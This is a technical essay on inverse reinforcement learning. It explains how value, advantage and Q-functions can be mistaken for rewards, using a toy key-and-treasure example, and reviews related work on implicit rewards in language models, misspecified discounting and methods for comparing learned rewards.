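An agent that maximises the advantage behaves like the perfect expert. An agent that maximises log π without a bonus for varied choices does better than the soft-optimal expert who supplied the demonstrations, because it goes straight to the treasure. That expert sometimes wastes a step and averages a true return of about 7.6.

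With Q* as the reward, waiting in K earns 8.1 at every step, for a total of 8.1/(1 − 0.9) = 81. Opening the door earns 9, then 10 in the treasure room and nothing afterwards, for a total of 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18. So the agent keeps the key forever and its true return is 0. With V*, waiting earns 9 at every step, for a total of 90. Soft Q-values don't help either, since waiting is then worth about 139 and opening the door about 80. In all three cases the agent fetches the key promptly, so its behaviour looks right until it should open the door.

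V* is safe as a potential but not as a reward. As a potential, it adds 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 to the agent's reward for entering K. When the agent leaves K one step later, the potential subtracts 9, which is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 at the time of entry, so the two cancel exactly. If the agent waits in K, each step adds another 8.1 and subtracts another 9, so waiting loses 0.9 a step. As a reward, V* adds 9 for every step in K and never subtracts anything, so the agent keeps collecting the value of the treasure without ever taking it.

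Q* has the same defect, because it equals A*(s, a) + V*(s). Subtracting V*(s), the value of the current state, removes the defect and gives the advantage. Subtracting γV*(s′), the discounted value of the next state, also removes it and gives the true reward. The two results differ by a shaping term with V* as its potential, so both produce the right behaviour here.

Q* is still the right guide for choosing a single action. An agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value in each state, without adding up later Q-values, behaves optimally. A planner that does add them up can act suboptimally. In the key example, an agent with Q* as its reward opens the door only if it plans with a discount factor below about 0.35.

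The mistake of treating a value as a reward can also go unnoticed in tasks where the best state is the one that ends the task. Suppose every step before End gives a reward of −1 and there is no treasure. The values of S, K, T and End are then −2.71, −1.9, −1 and 0. With V* as the reward, waiting in K gives −1.9 a step and totals −19, while opening the door totals −2.8, so the agent goes straight to End, as it should.

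### Log-probabilities and logits in language models

Researchers now apply the same formulas to language models. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added. These transitions are deterministic, and most papers set γ = 1.

For every possible next token, the model computes a score called a logit. It converts logits into probabilities using the same formula that converts soft Q-values into a soft-optimal expert's probabilities. This makes it natural to treat the logits as soft Q-values and the people who wrote the training text as soft-optimal experts.

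Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations, which raises the probability of each token in the demonstrations, has the same objective as IQ-Learn without a penalty on the reward. The log-probability of a token is then a shaped reward:

log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives a similar result. It trains a language model on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. Instead of a separate reward model, it uses β log(π/π_ref), where π_ref is the model before this training and β controls how far the new model, π, may move from it. Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 with a single score for each complete response. In 2024 they showed that the same ratio can score individual tokens (recounted in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025).

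The ideal model in DPO picks each token with probability π_ref(a | s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β). Taking logarithms and replacing Q(s, a) with r(s, a) + V(s′) gives:

β log(π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

So the ratio for a token is an advantage. It measures how much that token improved or worsened the response's prospects. A token can score highly because it sets up a good answer later, as picking up the key does. If we add up the ratios over a complete response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the response's reward minus the value of the prompt. Subtracting the prompt's value doesn't affect comparisons between two responses to the same prompt.

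Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, go one step further and apply the inverse soft Bellman operator to the logits. They call the result the "endogenous reward", because it needs no training beyond what the model has already had:

endogenous reward = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Here V comes from the logits and α is the weight on varied choices. If the logits were exactly the true soft Q-values, the inverse step would undo the shaping and recover the true reward. But next-token training leaves one number undetermined in each context, just as demonstrations do in each state. Wang and colleagues call this number C(s) and write the logits as Q(s, a) + C(s), so the inverse step returns r(s, a) + C(s) − C(s′).

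| Quantity | What it equals if the expert is soft-optimal | Potential in the result |
|---|---|---|
| log π | r + V(s′) − V(s) | The soft value V |
| β log(π/π_ref) | r + V(s′) − V(s), with V from DPO's problem | That V |
| Logit | Q + C(s) | None, because this isn't a shaped reward |
| Endogenous reward (α = 1) | r + C(s) − C(s′) | −C, which is unknown |

Wang and colleagues use the logits as estimates of value by assuming that C(s) usually varies less between contexts than the true value does. In support, they find that different models judge the same contexts similarly. This agreement is some evidence that the estimates aren't just noise, but it can't show that C(s) is small, because similarly trained models might have similar constants.

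*LC-ERD* (2026), a paper on rewards for reasoning models, argues that the inverse step removes the ambiguity and returns the unique reward of minimal size. The key example shows that this isn't true in general. There, applying the inverse step to the true soft Q-values returns the true reward, whose squares over all states and actions sum to 200. The reward log π fits equally well, but its squares sum to about 6.5. At one point, *LC-ERD* also equates the implicit reward with the logits themselves, which treats a Q-value as a reward, the same mistake that left the agent outside the door.

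Li, Xu and colleagues are more cautious. They accept that the true reward cannot be recovered and instead prove results about comparisons between responses. They also observe that their reward is a shaped version of the log-probability, but they go too far in claiming that the two have the same value function.

### Experiments with these rewards

Li, Xu and colleagues tested the endogenous reward on RM-Bench, which checks how often a reward gives the better of two responses the higher score. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, it was right 70.2% of the time. The best purpose-trained reward model in the comparison scored 70.1%, and the best method of prompting the same Qwen model to act as a judge scored 64.6%. The endogenous reward's accuracy was much lower on some subsets, including 53.2% on code and 49.4% on the hardest pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

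However, this test can't show whether the rewards for individual tokens are right. When the rewards are summed over a complete response, the values cancel, leaving the response's log-probability plus a number that depends on the prompt. The inverse Bellman step therefore doesn't affect which response scores higher. The benchmark measures how often the model assigns the better response a higher probability.

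The prompt also changes which responses score well. When Li, Xu and colleagues gave the model instructions for judging entertainment, it picked the preferred response 72% of the time on entertainment questions but only 30% of the time on academic ones. With instructions for academic questions, its accuracy on academic questions rose to 77%. This flexibility is useful, but it means a model has no single endogenous reward to discover.

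They then used the reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, which raised its average score on five benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. Their theory predicts some improvement, because the upper bound on a model's shortfall grows with the square of the response's length if the model merely imitates, but only in proportion to length if it is trained on the endogenous reward. Since the reward of a whole response is its log-probability plus a constant, this training makes likely responses even likelier. It can stop a model from producing nonsense, as the base model did in one of their examples, but it adds no outside information about which answers are correct. They show that a second round of training would change nothing, and they warn that training could amplify a model's existing biases.

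Li, Vu and colleagues tested the effect of the potential by training four open models on rewards derived from log-probabilities. GPT-4o compared the results with the same models after ordinary fine-tuning. Their main method scores each token by its log-probability under the fine-tuned model minus its log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning. Models trained this way won between 55% and 67% of comparisons on three benchmarks. Win rates fell by about 2 to 9 percentage points when the reward was log π + V(s) − V(s′), which removes the shaping by putting the values back in. In theory shaping doesn't change the best policy, so noisy values probably made learning harder.

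Using log π alone did even worse, with win rates between 40% and 51%. Log-probabilities are never positive, so every extra token lowers the total and training favours short answers. The poor result is also evidence against the assumption that people write text as soft-optimal experts with quality as their reward. If they did, the most likely response to a prompt would also be the best one, and maximising log π should have helped.

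Subtracting the halfway checkpoint fixes the preference for short answers but changes what the reward means. It becomes a shaped version of the difference between the reward implied by the finished model and the reward implied by the half-trained one. Li, Vu and colleagues describe it as measuring the competence gained in the second half of training. They prove that improvements on it carry over to the true reward, minus up to twice the response's length times the largest error on any token. For a response of several hundred tokens, that guarantee is weak unless the errors are tiny.

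The term "process reward", used for scores given to the intermediate steps of a task, is also ambiguous. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) explain that it usually means a Q-value in work that trains a separate reward model on scored steps, but an advantage in work that uses log-probability ratios. They built both kinds of model for agents that browse websites, play text games and use software tools. Choosing the best of five attempts with the Q-value model raised the average score from 52.7 to 61.5, while the advantage model raised it only to 54.7. The two models learned from different data, so the gap may not be due to the choice between Q-values and advantages.

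Xia and colleagues use these scores to rank attempts or partial attempts. A value is well suited to this because it measures how promising a position is, and ranking doesn't add the same value up twice. If someone instead trained an agent to maximise the sum of the first kind of "process reward" over all steps, the agent could collect more reward by lingering in a promising position, as in the key example.

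### Sensitivity to wording

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found a different problem with log-probability ratios. It compared two reward models built from the same language model and trained on the same preferences with the same objective. The implicit one scores a response by its log-probability ratio. The explicit one adds a small output layer that computes a score from the model's internal representation of the response.

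In one experiment, researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed, using four hand-written responses of each type. Both kinds of model learned to rank the original responses perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses without changing their meaning, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would get about 50% right, so training had taught the implicit models to prefer the reworded disagreement.

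Their analysis of the training updates explains how this can happen. An update that favours a response raises the probability of its particular tokens. Because probabilities must sum to 1, this can lower the probability of other tokens that would have fitted there, including those in a paraphrase. The explicit model's score instead depends on the internal representation, which tends to be similar for sentences with similar meanings. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that, for reward models in general, even a small change of wording leads to a different state, probably one that never appeared in training.

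Razin and colleagues also showed that an implicit model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to produce them, contrary to a popular alternative explanation for why implicit models do worse. They trained an implicit and an explicit model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but couldn't produce a single correct route.

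In larger tests with six models, implicit reward models usually did worse when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses, but did as well or better when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics or code. Shaping can't explain the worse results on reworded responses, because the tests compare complete responses to the same prompt, where the potentials cancel. Applying the inverse Bellman step would not change any of these rankings.

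## Modelling errors that push future value into the reward

So far, the observer has had the right model of the expert, so the true reward always fit the data, even if the data couldn't single it out. With a wrong model, the true reward may not fit. Choices reflect the sum of immediate reward and later value, so if the model leaves out some of the later value, the inferred immediate reward has to make up the difference. Things the expert values only as a means then appear to be rewarding in themselves.

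### Assuming too short a horizon

Suppose the expert discounts with γ, but the modeller assumes a smaller factor, γ′. The modeller needs a reward r′ that gives the expert's Q-values under γ′. We can find one by keeping V* as the value function and solving for the reward:

r′(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ′ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) = r(s, a) + (γ − γ′) Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)

This fit is exact. The largest Q*(s, a) in each state is V*(s), so V* solves the Bellman equation for r′ and γ′, and that equation has only one solution. The same derivation works for a soft-optimal expert, with the soft value in place of V*.

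So the reward for every step now includes γ − γ′ times the value of the next state. The table shows r′ in the key example, where the expert uses γ = 0.9. The last two rows show what an agent expects in K if it plans with r′ and the correct factor of 0.9.

| Step | γ′ = 0.9 (true reward) | γ′ = 0.8 | γ′ = 0.5 | γ′ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S to K (pick up key) | 0 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 8.1 |
| S to S (try locked door) | 0 | 0.81 | 3.24 | 7.29 |
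| K to T (open door) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| K to K (wait with key) | 0 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 8.1 |
| T to End (treasure) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Return from waiting in K forever | 0 | 9 | 36 | 81 |
| Return from opening the door | 9 | 10 | 13 | 18 |

If the reward is recovered with γ′ = 0.5, an agent that also plans with 0.5 copies the expert. Opening the door is worth 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, and waiting one step first is worth 3.6 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.1, which are exactly the expert's Q-values. But an agent that plans with 0.9 on the same reward keeps the key forever, because waiting forever is worth 36 and opening the door only 13. With γ′ = 0 the reward is Q* itself, and planning with 0.9 fails in the same way. In this example, an agent that plans with 0.9 goes wrong whenever γ′ is below about 0.79.

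Assuming too long a horizon has the opposite effect. With γ′ = 0.99, the recovered reward is −0.81 for picking up the key and −0.9 for opening the door, as if the expert disliked both.

A soft-optimal expert opens the door in K 79% of the time. The model would predict 94% under the true reward and γ′ = 0.5. A modeller with enough data would therefore reject the true reward and accept one that includes a bonus for the key.

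A good fit does not rule out this error. Economists have known since the 1990s that for any discount factor from 0 up to (but not including) 1, some reward explains the choices perfectly, as Abbring and Daljord (2018) note in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Researchers usually fix the discount factor at a plausible value, such as 0.95. To estimate it, they need a variable that changes people's prospects without changing their current rewards. One study of games consoles used the expected quality of future releases. Abbring and Daljord prove that, if we exclude values near 1, this approach narrows the discount factor to a finite set, but not always to a single value.

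Using a short horizon on purpose can also make sense. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound how much worse the learned policy can be than the expert's. Their bound has one term for the error from having few demonstrations, which grows as γ′ rises, and another for the error from planning too short-sightedly, which shrinks to zero as γ′ approaches γ. With little data, the best γ′ can therefore lie below γ, and their experiments on four tasks supported this.

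Xu and colleagues explain the first term partly by the number of policies that can be optimal at a given γ′, which they say grows with the horizon. Under their own definition, however, this number is the same at every discount factor, because a reward of 1 for a policy's action in each state and 0 for all other actions makes that policy optimal at any γ′. The trade-off still holds because the first term also contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ′)². But they plan with the same γ′ they used to fit the reward, and they evaluate only the resulting policy, so their result doesn't show that it is safe to plan further ahead with the reward or to read it as a list of what the expert wants.

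### Any behaviour fits a short-sighted planner

Setting γ′ to 0 assumes that the expert considers only the next reward. This is one case of a more general problem described in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). The paper models a person as a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

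Without assumptions about the planner, we can't infer anything about the reward from the policy. Any policy is compatible with any reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy. A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, can also produce any policy if the reward is 1 for the actions that policy takes and 0 for all others. If the policy is optimal for some reward, a greedy planner can also produce it by using that reward's Q* as the immediate reward.

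Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity doesn't rule out such explanations, even though they seem contrived. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Applying a planner to its reward takes very little code, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy it produces. But turning a policy into the greedy planner and its reward also takes very little code, so this explanation is about as simple as any can be. A realistic account of someone's goals and biases has to be longer, because it also separates their mistakes from their intentions. If we reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back, we get an explanation with the opposite goals that fits equally well and is about as simple.

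This argument is only partly formal, since program length depends on the programming language. It also doesn't match how people normally use IRL. They choose the planner in advance, which hides the ambiguity without resolving it. A modeller who picks too short-sighted a planner gets a single reward that fits the behaviour well but gives value to things the person wanted only as means. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about rewards or planners that behaviour can't provide, and that watching the person in more environments won't necessarily supply them.

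### Demonstrations that stop before the goal

Recordings often end before the expert reaches the goal. If the modeller treats the end of the recording as the end of the task, the last state has zero value in the model. But the expert chose actions knowing the task would continue. To match the expert's Q-values, the reward for the last recorded step has to be r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′). This is the wrong-discount formula with γ′ = 0, applied only to that step.

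Suppose every recording in the key example starts in S and lasts one step. The soft-optimal expert reaches for the key 76% of the time. The true reward is 0 for both actions, so a one-step model with that reward predicts 50%. The model predicts 76% only if the reward for reaching exceeds the reward for trying the door by about 1.14, the difference between the two actions' log-probabilities. An agent trained on this reward fetches the key but has no reason to open the door.

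Longer recordings shift the problem to a later step. If they last two steps, they end as the expert enters the treasure room, one step before the treasure gives any reward. A reward of 9 for opening the door and 0 for everything else, including the treasure, then explains a perfect expert's behaviour.

Real records can omit goals systematically. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a student who goes online most days to read course notes and Wikipedia. A web company probably has a record of the reading but is less likely to have one of the exam or the internship that followed. They also point out that most available data consists of short snapshots of many people. Two people who behave differently in these snapshots may have different goals or may be at different stages of the same plan.

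The same thing happens when people compare short clips of behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, discuss a person who watches clips of chess and prefers those in which the opponent loses a queen. The person only wants to win, and likes the capture because it makes winning more likely. The usual model scores a clip by adding up the rewards within it, which leaves out the position at the end. Without discounting, a person who does consider the final position would score a clip as:

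r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + V(s_T)

Here V(s_T) is how well the person expects things to go from the last state. If all the clips start in the same state, the usual model can reproduce these choices exactly with the shaped reward r + V(s′) − V(s), which adds up to the same score minus a constant. In chess, the recovered reward would then include a bonus for capturing the queen. Marklund and Van Roy instead learn V as a separate function, so the value of the final position doesn't have to go into the reward.

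### Missing features and missing links

Many reward models are weighted sums of features chosen in advance, such as miles of motorway. If the expert's goal isn't among the features, fitting the model puts weight on features that tend to accompany it.

Suppose the only feature in the key example is whether the agent has the key, which it keeps after opening the door. The feature is then 1 in K, T and End, and 0 in S. Fitting its weight to a soft-optimal expert gives a reward of about 0.85 per step with the key. This predicts the expert's choices in S exactly. But in K it predicts that the expert will open the door only 50% of the time, because the expert has the key either way. The expert actually opens it 79% of the time, so here the modelling error is visible in the fit. It would not be visible with a perfect expert, because any positive weight makes all of that expert's actions optimal,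 although opening the door in K is only tied for best.

A model can also include the goal but leave out how the expert gets there. Suppose the modeller knows about the treasure but wrongly believes that the key doesn't fit the door, so that trying the door in K leaves the agent in K. If P′ is the assumed dynamics, the exact fit is:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P′(s′ | s, a)] V*(s′)

This gives 0.9 × (10 − 9) = 0.9 for trying the door in K. According to the modeller, the expert stands outside and tries the door forever because each attempt is worth 0.9, for a discounted total of exactly 9.

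Steinhardt and Evans explain why prediction accuracy may favour such mistakes. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal could predict all of them, but a small error in its account of how the work leads to the goal could bring it below 99%. The longer the plan, the less accuracy we lose by mistaking the means for the end. If a short cut appears, though, the first model wrongly predicts that the person will carry on with the boring work.

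They consider the objection that real behaviour has more detail than this. People study differently for an exam than for fun, so a model with the right goal should predict the details better. They reply that this advantage doesn't always show up in practice. Linguists expected language models based on sentence structure to predict the next word better than models that used only the preceding words, but the simpler models were more accurate. This comparison shows that the risk is real, but gives little evidence of how often it arises in IRL.

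### How large the errors can be

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the model of the expert are harmless. Assuming the wrong amount of randomness is harmless for a soft-optimal expert, because it only rescales the reward and adds shaping. But under nearly any natural model of the expert, a reward recovered with the wrong discount factor or dynamics is not guaranteed to have the right optimal policies. Skalse and Abate presumed that a small error would still give similar policies, but left the question open.

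*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if they rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are almost unrelated. If the assumed discount factor or dynamics are wrong by any amount, no method can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the recovered reward and the true one. This holds for both perfect and soft-optimal experts.

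Shaping cancels only under the discount factor it was built for. If an agent plans with γ but the shaping was built for γ′, then (γ′ − γ)Φ(K) remains when the agent enters K and leaves one step later. This remainder can be arbitrarily large because Φ(K) can be.

In the example with the key, suppose γ′ is 0.89, an error of just 0.01. The fit r′ from the first formula in this section is harmless. Adding shaping with Φ(K) = −100 and zero elsewhere gives another reward that fits just as well. This reward is −88.91 for picking up the key, 11.09 for each step of waiting with it and 100.1 for opening the door. When the agent plans with a discount factor of 0.9, waiting forever is worth 110.9 and opening the door is worth 109.1, so the agent fetches the key and never opens the door.

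But this took rewards of around 100 to distort a task whose only true reward is 10. A smaller error in γ′ requires larger shaping, and an algorithm that favours small rewards would not pick this reward function. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to remove the guarantee. Their theorem shows that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee safety by itself, but not that typical errors are this large.

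They also prove that small errors in the observed policy can cause large errors in the recovered reward. If an expert is almost indifferent between two policies, a tiny change in behaviour can reverse which one the expert seems to prefer. Requiring rewards to be a certain size doesn't prevent this, because shaping can make a reward large without making the expert's preferences any stronger.

A wrong discount factor does no harm if we know that only one transition has any reward and the dynamics are deterministic, because the discount factor then doesn't affect which policies are optimal. Skalse and Abate mention this exception in the 2022 paper, but they leave out the condition that the dynamics are deterministic. Without it, if a quick route reaches the reward half the time and a slow route always reaches it, a patient agent may take the slow route and an impatient one the quick route.

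### People who don't discount exponentially

All of these results assume that the expert multiplies rewards by the same factor for each step of delay. Experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k is a constant, so the weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly. People who discount this way can change their minds just because time has passed.

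*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym example. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30 and going home 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it beats going home. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

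A "resolute" person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A "naive" person buys the membership and then goes home. A "sophisticated" person foresees that they would go home, so they never buy the membership.

An observer who assumes exponential discounting will infer the wrong reward from the naive person's behaviour. The observer sees someone buy a membership and go home. If going home has a reward of 0, this behaviour is optimal only if buying the membership has a reward of at least 0. The true reward for buying it is −1, and the person bought it only as a means to get fit.

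The recovered reward can still be wrong when the observer knows how the person discounts. Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly any environment where episodes must end, every reward has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour in a naive or sophisticated person but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with factor γ. The only exception is if the person's discounting over the first step equals γ. So we can't rely on a reward recovered from a hyperbolic discounter to train a standard agent, which discounts exponentially. Skalse and Abate leave open how large the errors become when the observer also assumes the wrong discount function.

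Assuming the wrong discount function can also hide one of the agent's ends. Steinhardt and Evans simulated Alice, who has nine days to complete a tedious task and does it on the last one. An exponential discounter would do the task on the first day or not at all. After Alice had waited six days, a model that assumed optimal choices with some random error assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. Even after she finished it, the estimated reward was barely higher than before the first observation. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

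Under some conditions, choices can reveal both the discounting and the reward. Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, proves this for a sophisticated person in a task with a fixed end. The proof uses changes in the person's choices as the end approaches. If they choose differently in the same situation, the change shows how much weight they give to the future. In Skalse and Abate's models, a sophisticated person's choice depends only on the current state, so there is no such change to observe.

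## Checking a recovered reward for instrumental value

A reward can predict the demonstrations perfectly and still give reward for getting the key, so we can learn little about instrumental value from a good fit. The easiest check is to read the reward's values for a few well-chosen steps. Removing the shaping before reading them takes some computation. Training agents in altered environments takes the most work, but it gives the most direct evidence.

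### Reading the values

The function an algorithm returns may not be a reward. Each of the functions usually returned instead has a pattern we can look for.

| Function | Pattern | In the key example |
|---|---|---|
| A* | The highest value is the same in every state | 0 in S, K, T and End |
| log π of a soft-optimal expert | The exponentials of the values in each state sum to 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 in S, 0.21 + 0.79 in K |
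| Q* | A step with no true reward has γ times the highest value in the next state | Picking up the key has 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| V* | All actions in a state have the same value, which grows by a factor of 1/γ with each step towards the goal | 8.1, 9, 10 |
| GAIL's discriminator | The value is about the same everywhere | 0.5 |

If the best action has the same value in every state, a recovered reward is probably an advantage function. But a real reward of 0 for legal driving and −1 for each offence would produce the same pattern. In an advantage function, though, the penalties depend on how much later reward an action gives up, as with the −0.81 and −0.9 for wasted steps in the key example.

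Another useful check is the total discounted reward around a loop that achieves nothing. Suppose the agent could drop the key and return to S. With the shaped reward whose potentials are 0, 5, 5 and 0, it gains 4.5 for picking up the key and loses 5 for dropping it one step later. Discounted to the start of the loop, the loss is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the total is zero. With a bonus of 0.5 for every step that starts with the key in hand, the total for the same loop is 0.45.

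Without discounting, shaping always sums to zero around a loop, so if a loop that achieves nothing has a positive total reward, the error can't be shaping alone. With discounting, shaping adds −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s) to a loop of n steps from s, which is positive if the potential is negative. For example, with Φ(K) = −100 and zero elsewhere, waiting with the key gives a reward of 10 a step. This is harmless because opening the door gives 100.

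We can correct for this by dividing the loop's total by 1 − γⁿ, which gives the value of repeating the loop forever. If shaping is the only error, this value is −Φ(s) for every useless loop from the same state s. With the bonus of 0.5, trying the locked door forever is worth 0, but picking up and dropping the key forever is worth 0.45/0.19, or about 2.4, so no potential can produce both values.

A neural network that scores images has too many possible inputs to check them all, so we have to choose which ones to try. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, used saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect the output, to guess what a reward function was doing. They then tested their guesses on images they made by hand.

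One of Michaud and colleagues' rewards came from a small grid where an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block in one of two corners. The agent covers the block when it arrives, hiding it from view. The saliency map suggested that the network's output depended mainly on the image after the step, and they guessed that it gave 0 if a goal was visible and 1 if not. The hand-made images supported this. With no goal in the grid, the network gave about 1, as if the agent had just arrived. With two goals, it gave about 0 even when the agent had just reached one of them.

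Yet agents trained on this reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even in a new version of the grid with two goals. Adding an object that removes all the goals would expose the fault, because an agent trained on this reward would go straight to that object.

They found something similar in the arcade game Seaquest, where the learned reward relied on the score display. Removing the display made the reward much noisier, but an agent trained on it still scored 540, compared with 934 for an agent trained on the true reward. Saliency maps show what changes a reward's output, but a small change in output can reverse the best policy, while a large one can be harmless.

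These networks learned directly from the true reward for each step, which is much easier than IRL, and their faults weren't instrumental value. But hand-made inputs can also help us look for instrumental value. In the key example, we could empty the treasure room and add up the recovered reward along the path from S to End. With the potentials 0, 5, 5 and 0, the 4.5 for picking up the key disappears by the end of the path, leaving a total of 0. With the bonus of 0.5, a total of 0.45 remains, even though the key is now useless. (This assumes that the learned function responds correctly to the empty room.)

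### Removing the shaping before comparing rewards

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give a formula that turns a reward into a canonical form, which is the same for all its shaped versions:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The average is over states S and S′ and an action A, drawn independently from fixed distributions. To see how the shaping cancels, suppose we raise the potential of K by 5. Every step into K gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and every step out of K loses 5. For a step into K, the first term in the brackets adds 0.9 times the average reward for leaving K. That average has fallen by 5, so the term falls by 4.5 and cancels the gain. For a step out of K, the second term subtracts the same average, which restores the lost 5. The last term removes the remaining constant.

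In the key example, with all four states equally likely, the canonical form is 6.75 for any step into the treasure room and −2.25 for any other step. The true reward and all its shaped versions have this same canonical form. But it is a poor guide to what the expert wants, because it gives the highest reward for opening the door. For any state-only reward, the formula moves the reward one step earlier, to the step that enters the state.

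The EPIC distance (for "equivalent-policy invariant comparison") uses the canonical form to measure how far apart two rewards are. It equals √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two canonical forms over a chosen mix of transitions. The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite rewards. The table gives distances from the true reward in the key example, with every combination of state, action and next state equally likely.

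| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Does the agent open the door in the original environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Any shaped version that reads the next state | 0 | Yes |
| Bonus of 0.5 per step that starts with the key in hand | 0.02 | Yes |
| Bonus of 2 per step that starts with the key in hand | 0.10 | No |
| A* stored as a table of states and actions | 0.59 | Yes |

The bonus of 2 is fairly close to the true reward by this measure, but it makes the agent keep the key forever. Gleave and colleagues prove that the distance limits how much true return an agent can lose, even in a new environment. The limit is:

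loss ≤ 16K × (size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

K is large if the chosen mix rarely includes the steps that the agents take. For the bonus of 2, the theorem's limit on the loss is more than 2,000, although the loss in the key example can't exceed 8.1. So the theorem guarantees that the loss goes to zero as the distance does, but a distance of 0.1 doesn't show that a reward is safe.

The measured distance between two rewards also depends on which transitions are used to compare them. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward in a simulated maze except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on transitions from an agent moving at random, which rarely found the spot, but 0.397 on a mixture of random and expert behaviour. An agent trained on Mirage scored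 −30.4, against −5.19 for one trained on the true reward.

The formula also uses rewards for steps that can't happen, such as going from outside the locked room directly to End. Gleave and colleagues include these steps deliberately, because they may be possible in another environment. But a learned reward hasn't been trained on them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that the learned values for these steps may be inaccurate, which would make the distance inaccurate too.

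The main obstacle is that measuring a recovered reward's distance from the true reward requires knowing the true reward. Without it, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards from several methods and placing more trust in the largest group that agrees. This works only if the methods make different mistakes. If they all assume the expert is more short-sighted than it is, they may all give the same mistaken reward for picking up the key.

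Some researchers instead compare the total returns that two rewards give to complete runs. This comparison can't reveal shaping if every run starts in the same state. Gleave and colleagues prove that when the starting states vary, shaping with large potentials in those states can make two unrelated rewards look almost identical or almost opposite.

### Searching for a simpler equivalent

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, use another approach that doesn't require the true reward. They search for the potential that makes the recovered reward easiest to read and show people the result. One of their measures is the reward's average absolute value, and minimising it favours sparse rewards, which are zero for most steps. Another measure favours rewards that change little from one step to the next.

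They tested this in a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 1 in one corner. They hid that reward under shaping based on the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, or random potentials. In each case the search recovered a reward close to the original.

In the key example, the same search fails. The table shows three equivalent rewards and, for each, the sum of its absolute values over the eight state-action pairs.

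| Reward | Sum of absolute values | Number of non-zero values |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for either action in the treasure room (the true reward) | 20 | 2 |
| 9 for opening the door | 9 | 1 |
| A* | 1.71 | 2 |

Minimising the sum gives A*, which has no reward for the treasure. Minimising the number of non-zero values would be no better, because it favours a reward for opening the door. The grid probably gives a different result because it has more ways to waste a step. An advantage has to penalise every wasted step, and there are hundreds in a grid of 100 squares but only two in the key example.

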